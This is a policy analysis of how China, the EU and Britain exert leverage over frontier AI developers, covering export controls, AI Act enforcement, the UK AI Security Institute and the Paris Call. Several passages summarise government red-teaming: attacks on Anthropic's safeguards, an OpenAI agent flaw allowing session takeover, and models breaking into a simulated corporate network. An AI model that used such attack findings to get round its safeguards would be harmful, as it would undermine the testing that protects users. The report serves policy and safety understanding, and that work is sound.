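Huawei can't yet supply enough chips to meet demand. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. The constraint was chips rather than electricity, because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and its best ones do less work per unit of energy.

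A comparison of two sites can't establish the national gap, but another estimate is similar. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5 per cent of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. He also said it took four Huawei chips to match one Nvidia chip. Liang had a reason to emphasize the shortage, because his audience might pay for more chips.

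This shortage strengthens the government because subsidized computing is a more valuable reward when developers can't get enough elsewhere. But it also weakens the government, because each Nvidia chip that officials turn away slows the developers they are trying to help.

### Limits on releasing model weights

Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of at least some models. In July 2026 the commerce ministry discussed possible limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Officials considered stopping foreigners from downloading the weights of the most advanced models while letting them use the models online, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. They also asked about barring foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced chips to Chinese designs. Cheung and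 Wang add that officials raised the idea of treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence.

Companies warned that tighter controls could slow innovation and hurt them abroad, but meanwhile they kept publishing models. Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule, though nothing suggests that it was trying to release them before a ban.

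On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The draft was much milder than the July ideas.

| Treatment in the draft | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Banned | Models trained on the state's "core data", agents built mainly for defence or critical infrastructure, and tools that generate malicious code |
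| Restricted, so exporters need a licence | Models trained on "important data", agents above a set performance level, and tools that find software vulnerabilities |
| Automatic licence or similar easing | Open-source releases, data centres that Chinese companies run abroad, and having chips made abroad |
| Outside the rules | Online access through websites, apps and other software, and technology already in the public domain |

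The ban on malicious-code tools and the limits on vulnerability discovery appear in EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Most of the other details come from the ministries and from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster. Its article, republished as Wallstreetcn's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, quotes lawyers who took part in the consultations and said that many of the companies' concerns had led to changes in the text. A state-linked account has an incentive to describe the process as friendly, but the drafts support it on two points. In July officials were considering limits on weight downloads and foreign chipmaking, and in October they offered an easier licence for both.

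The draft also sets thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability among the world's top ten. President Biden used the same number of training operations in 2023. DeepSeek's V3 model of 2024 needed only about a thirtieth of that, so an efficient developer could stay below it for some time. The top-ten test is harder to avoid, and its result depends on which ranking officials use and can change whenever a competitor releases a new model.

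Companies must already register certain technology exports while the ministries finalise the list. Wallstreetcn reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within six days and received permission for open-source release and overseas licensing. The comment period ended on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final list by early December. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. So far, Beijing has gained advance notice of releases but is not publicly known to have stopped any. The lawyers said they were still waiting for clearer instructions, which will determine whether licences remain automatic for models above the thresholds.

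### How rivalry changes the bargaining

Competition between the United States and China gives officials in both countries a reason to intervene, because a technology that could decide a conflict seems too important to leave to private companies. Developers can respond that any delay helps the other side.

President Trump's refusal to sign the May 2026 draft of the order on reviewing new models may fit this pattern. The version he signed in June had a shorter review, plausibly because of worry about losing ground to China, and The Cairo Review complains of that order's "tiresome insistence" on American dominance in AI. But a shorter review also suited the companies commercially, so the episode is only modest evidence that rivalry with China gave them leverage.

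The reported omission of open-weight models from the American review is similar. Including them could have delayed American companies while Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen models remained free to download. That would explain the exemption, though officials haven't confirmed it.

The argument's weight depends on the size of the American lead. A 30-day review uses up about 4 per cent of that lead if Liang is right that China is two years behind, but a third of it if the gap is three months. A review before release also doesn't have to stop a company from training its next model, so the delay may reduce the developer's sales more than it slows the country's progress.

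Chinese developers made the same kind of argument in July, and the October draft suggests that it worked. Chinese officials can also point to American actions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos worried them, and Chinese companies responded by trying to build their own versions. Five days after the draft appeared, Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) carried the commerce ministry's objection to American penalties. American sanctions leave a developer with fewer foreign partners and make it more dependent on its own government.

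The Cairo Review warns that China and the United States each mistake the other's growing oversight for militarization. Chinese analysts treat the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that American labs belong to a national security project. Americans often assume the same of Chinese labs, although the journal finds no evidence that they are deeply involved in military work. In September the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. If they ever agreed on similar reviews, developers in both countries would find it harder to argue that caution only helps the other country.

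### What Beijing can't easily control

The Manus order and the travel limits make it harder for established founders to leave, but they can't stop a student from going abroad and starting a company there. They also give young founders a reason to incorporate outside China before they have Chinese offices, investors or technology that officials could claim.

Chinese developers also need foreign customers, and open weights help win them. Li Zixuan of Zhipu said that American customers "just don't accept your API", meaning that they won't send their data to a Chinese company's servers. They may still run a downloaded model on their own computers. The October draft leaves online access unrestricted, but that helps little if customers don't trust the company with their data. Limits on weights would hurt ByteDance less, because it keeps its Doubao models closed.

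The government also has diplomatic reasons for openness. In July, 29 countries became founding members of a Chinese-led AI organization that promises developing countries access to the technology. Singapore's national AI programme has already built a model on Qwen. If China imposed restrictions abruptly, it would look as unreliable a supplier as the United States did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

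Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. Developers have made more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen on the platform Hugging Face, and neither Alibaba nor a regulator can track where the copies go. A Zhipu engineer told Cheung and Wang that this hardly threatens China, because few people have enough computers to run the largest models at scale and the United States already has better ones. That reasoning holds up reasonably well for rival states, but it is weak for criminals because they could rent enough computing power to run a single copy.

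Some Chinese scholars want to keep the most dangerous models unpublished. Huang Li, for example, proposes barring the release of weights that would help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Such a rule would have to apply before publication, so Beijing's leverage over an open-weight developer depends on the developer's next model. Beijing loses most of that leverage each time it allows a release.

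## Europe and Britain: leverage without the leading developers

China can put pressure on the people who build its models because they live there. The European Union and Britain have little such leverage over OpenAI or Anthropic, whose owners, computers and senior staff are mostly in the United States. The EU instead regulates what these companies may sell to its 450 million residents, while Britain offers to test their models and asks for access in return.

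CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a study by a Brussels think tank that received support from Amazon and Microsoft, counts a state as controlling AI only if it is willing and able to. Britain, Canada and Japan are weak by that test, because private power over AI is concentrated and largely held by foreign companies. The EU has shown more will by passing a strict law, but has only begun to find out how much it can enforce.

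### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do a wide range of tasks. Since 2 August 2025, developers of new models have had to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

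The Act places heavier duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 reporting order. These developers must notify the European Commission, try to make the model misbehave in tests, reduce the serious risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

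The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model or have outside experts do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. American officials review new models without a comparable statute, but their informal pressure has produced faster results.

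The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, softened other parts of the Act. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These systems include software that screens job applicants and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment also banned apps that generate fake nude images of real people. It did not change the main duties for general-purpose models or when enforcement starts, so frontier developers got little of the relief, most of which went to businesses that apply AI.

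Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signers.

Meta still has to obey the Act, but it must prove compliance in some other way and can expect more questions. The Commission may also take a signer's commitments into account when it sets a fine. The code is therefore an incentive attached to a mandate. Refusing to sign had few consequences for Meta in 2025, when the Commission could not yet fine anyone under these rules.

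### Eleven days' revenue

Three per cent of a year's revenue is about eleven days' sales. Meta took in roughly $200 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be around $6 billion. OpenAI took in about $13 billion that year, so its maximum would be around $390 million. The Act uses revenue from the previous financial year, so the cap lags behind a fast-growing company's current revenue. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate its revenue would cover the maximum fine in less than four days.

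Losing the EU market would hurt a developer more than a fine. If a developer makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, the maximum fine equals about eight weeks of its EU revenue, so an order to withdraw a model for longer than that would cost more in lost sales. Withdrawal also takes effect sooner, because companies can contest fines for years. Intel contested a €1.06 billion antitrust fine from 2009 until the EU's highest court rejected it in 2024.

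Italy showed in 2023 that a single country can win changes this way. Its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way for users to object to the use of their data in training. Although the Italian market was small, the changes were inexpensive and other European regulators were following the case.

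Developers can use market access against regulators too. In 2024, Meta withheld Llama models that can process images from users in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones until spring 2025 and blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he retracted the statement within days.

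The difference probably comes from what each company stood to lose. Meta gave Llama away, so it lost few sales by withholding it in Europe, and Apple kept selling phones there. OpenAI would have lost paying customers to its rivals by leaving. A threat to delay one feature is therefore more believable than a threat to leave, and it can still work if European businesses blame Brussels for the delay.

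The Act also has less influence over a model that a developer still uses only internally, because the Commission has no product to withdraw from the market. If the company never released the model in Europe, officials would have little basis for acting.

### American pressure on European rules

The US government can penalise Europe for enforcing its digital rules. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations burden American companies. That November Howard Lutnick, visiting Brussels, linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules. In December, after the Commission fined Musk's social network X €120 million, the US Trade Representative threatened restrictions on European service companies, naming several, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton,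 a former commissioner who had championed the rules, from entering the country.

If the United States responds to a fine with tariffs, some of the cost falls on European exporters that have nothing to do with AI. The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. Raising tariffs on all of those goods by one percentage point would add about €5 billion a year, close to the largest fine the Commission could impose on Meta. A commissioner who wants to punish an American developer may therefore have to persuade governments that worry about their carmakers.

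There is little evidence that American pressure caused the changes to the AI Act. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus five days before Lutnick's visit, but European companies including Airbus, ASML and Mistral had asked for a two-year delay months earlier, and the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. If Washington had dictated the changes, they would presumably have helped American frontier developers more. Pressure could still lead the Commission not to open a case, which outsiders would miss.

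The EU has ways to retaliate. A 2023 regulation against economic coercion lets it restrict another country's access to public contracts and to its market for services. The EU is also home to ASML, the Dutch company that makes all the machines used to print the most advanced chips. But withholding those machines would hurt chipmakers in Taiwan long before it hurt OpenAI. ASML also relies on light sources built in California, so Washington could retaliate.

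### What Britain offers

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, can't order a developer to do anything. Instead, it offers developers skilled testing and contact with British intelligence specialists, whose expertise on hackers and weapons is hard for a company to hire.

Developers have found this useful. In 2025 Anthropic let the institute and its American counterpart attack successive versions of its safeguards, and gave them some prototypes with protections removed. The two bodies found weaknesses serious enough that Anthropic rebuilt part of the system. They also found flaws in an OpenAI agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session.

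A joint test in July 2026 suggests how far this access goes. The institutes compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 with leading American models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached step 28.5, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The testers ran the American models with their system-level safeguards turned off, which ordinary customers can't do, so the developers almost certainly helped.

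Companies cooperate with Britain's AI Security Institute voluntarily. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should help to test new models before release. Britain has since signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that describe shared aims, such as exchanging information about risks and using AI in public services. The memoranda create no legal obligations, and they give the institute no right to see a particular model or to delay its release.

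No developer is publicly known to have rejected the institute outright, but some have been slow to give it access. *Politico* reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only leading laboratory to have given it any access before a release. The following year, *TIME* reported that Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its promise, but it suffered no penalty.

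The UK government promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models, but a binding law has been slow to arrive. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers were still struggling two years later to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Two days earlier he had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis about what they were seeing in their research. The latest budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

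So far the exchange has brought Britain more knowledge than control, since knowing about a danger doesn't give ministers the power to stop it. The institute wrote to Burnham on 29 November that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models" and that this appeared to be speeding up development. Burnham read the passage to MPs, and Byrne (2026) published it in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. A government without that access would probably have learned less, and later.

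Britain's bargaining position is also weaker than the EU's, because a developer would lose far fewer customers by leaving. In early 2025, for example, Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to customers' encrypted backups, and Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest encryption from British users. American officials objected, and in August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had dropped the demand. But newspapers soon reported a narrower order covering only British users.

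The institute could gain influence if other governments accepted its results, since a developer would rather go through one good test than twenty. Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to share information on frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Britain has one large developer, Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, but its American parent company owns the models.

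### The "kill switch"

In June 2026, none of this did much to protect Britain and the EU from the US export order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the order made no exception for allies. When Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for approved American institutions, British and French cyber-defenders were still waiting for theirs.

France's Council for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Affairs, an official advisory body, called the shutdown "the materialization of the kill switch", as quoted by Fried. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

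The phrase describes the effect better than the intention. Nobody has shown that officials meant to put pressure on Europe, and American customers lost the models too. But a company that depends on a model suffers the same interruption whatever the motive, and officials now know that a single letter is enough to cause it. A later administration could use the same power in a dispute over tariffs or the AI Act.

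The danger for cyber defence grows as attacks become cheaper. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company, up from almost nothing eighteen months earlier, and that a full attempt cost about £65. Defenders in a country that had lost access to such models would fall behind attackers who could still use them. Woodward and Rogoyski caution that most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, which any country can fix without a frontier model.

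### Ways to depend less on Washington

Building a domestic frontier model is the most complete answer to the lack of a leading developer, and the most expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. On that trend, if training a leading model costs €1 billion today, training one in three years would cost between €8 billion and €43 billion. The EU plans to raise €20 billion for large AI computing centres, while private investors put $286 billion into American AI in 2025 alone. A European laboratory that trains on Nvidia chips also still depends on the US government's goodwill.

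Several countries could share the cost. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025), a group including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio proposed this for mid-sized economies in November 2025. The group warned that countries without frontier models or the hardware to train them would have to choose "between dependence and weakness". Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) reported that eight European groups agreed in December 2026 to collaborate on AI.

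Europe has pooled its resources for this reason before. The United States deliberately degraded civilian GPS signals until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis, so Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo. The system worked, but its first services began only in December 2016, more than a decade after governments approved it. Satellites age slowly enough to allow for that delay, but an AI model that arrived ten years late would be worthless.

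Open-weight models are available now, and nobody can switch off a copy that runs on a European computer. But even the best are weaker than the leading closed models. In the July test, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 attempts to exploit browser flaws, while the most capable closed models did so about 20 times. Open models are therefore a good backup for routine work but less useful to a security team facing the newest attacks. Beijing could also restrict future releases of Chinese open models.

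Buying from several suppliers costs less by comparison, though staff have to test each model and keep software compatible with all of them. It protects against trouble at one company, but not against an order that covers every American developer. Suppose that in a given year each American supplier has an independent 5 per cent chance of being shut off, and that there is a 2 per cent chance of an order shutting off all of them. Adding a second American supplier cuts the risk of losing access through separate shut-offs from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent, but the risk from a general order stays at 2 per cent unless the buyer also has a European or open-weight backup.

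Governments could also negotiate guaranteed access, with notice before any shutdown and an exception for hospitals and cyber-defenders, but they would struggle to make the US government honour the deal. President Biden's last major export rule on AI gave preferential treatment to eighteen close allies, only ten of them in the EU, and the Trump administration scrapped it four months later. A contract with the developer would be even weaker, because no company can promise to ignore American law.

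A stronger guarantee would be a copy of the model in a European data centre. Officials in Washington couldn't turn it off remotely, but the developer would have to trust the host with its most valuable secret. The legal risk would remain, because Lutnick's June order covered transfers within a foreign country as well as exports to it. European governments would also have to offer something in return, as the Gulf states did when they offered investment and security promises in exchange for chips. Europe could offer public contracts or joint testing, but it would be more reluctant to offer lenient enforcement of the AI Act, the concession Washington might value most.

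### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video, and announced a declaration on AI safety. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) sets out commitments on testing, accountability and warnings about serious incidents. It has no deadlines, and Stanciuc reported that it sets no common risk limits. The French group CeSIA, which campaigns for AI safety, called it weak.

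| Subject | What the signers promise | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent experts | Whether a given model needs it, since the promise applies only "where appropriate" |
| Shutdown | Developers will have ways to stop their models, including during training and internal use | When they must use them |
| Test results | Signers will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format | Who decides what is sensitive |
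| Incidents | Signers recognize the value of sharing timely information | Whether to create a mechanism for doing so |

The shutdown commitment is the most useful because it applies to models that a company uses only internally, which the AI Act covers poorly. It is also easy to check in principle, since a developer either has a shutdown mechanism or doesn't, but the declaration doesn't make anyone responsible for checking.

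Official lists of the signers differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one company, Japan's Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the declaration was still open to new endorsements, so the three countries probably joined late. Signing was a change of course for Britain, which had refused to sign the declaration of an earlier Paris summit in February 2025, citing national security concerns and a lack of practical clarity on global governance, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*.

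The United States and China, the two governments with the most power over frontier developers, did not sign the declaration, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Google, Meta and xAI, three of the largest American developers, did not sign either. The companies that did sign had mostly accepted similar commitments elsewhere, so it is hard to credit the declaration with changing their conduct.

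Burnham hopes to bring in the absent governments through the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Britain takes over its presidency in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact", under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts would check how they manage risks. The G20 works by consensus, so Washington or Beijing could block any wording, and its agreements don't bind companies. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.
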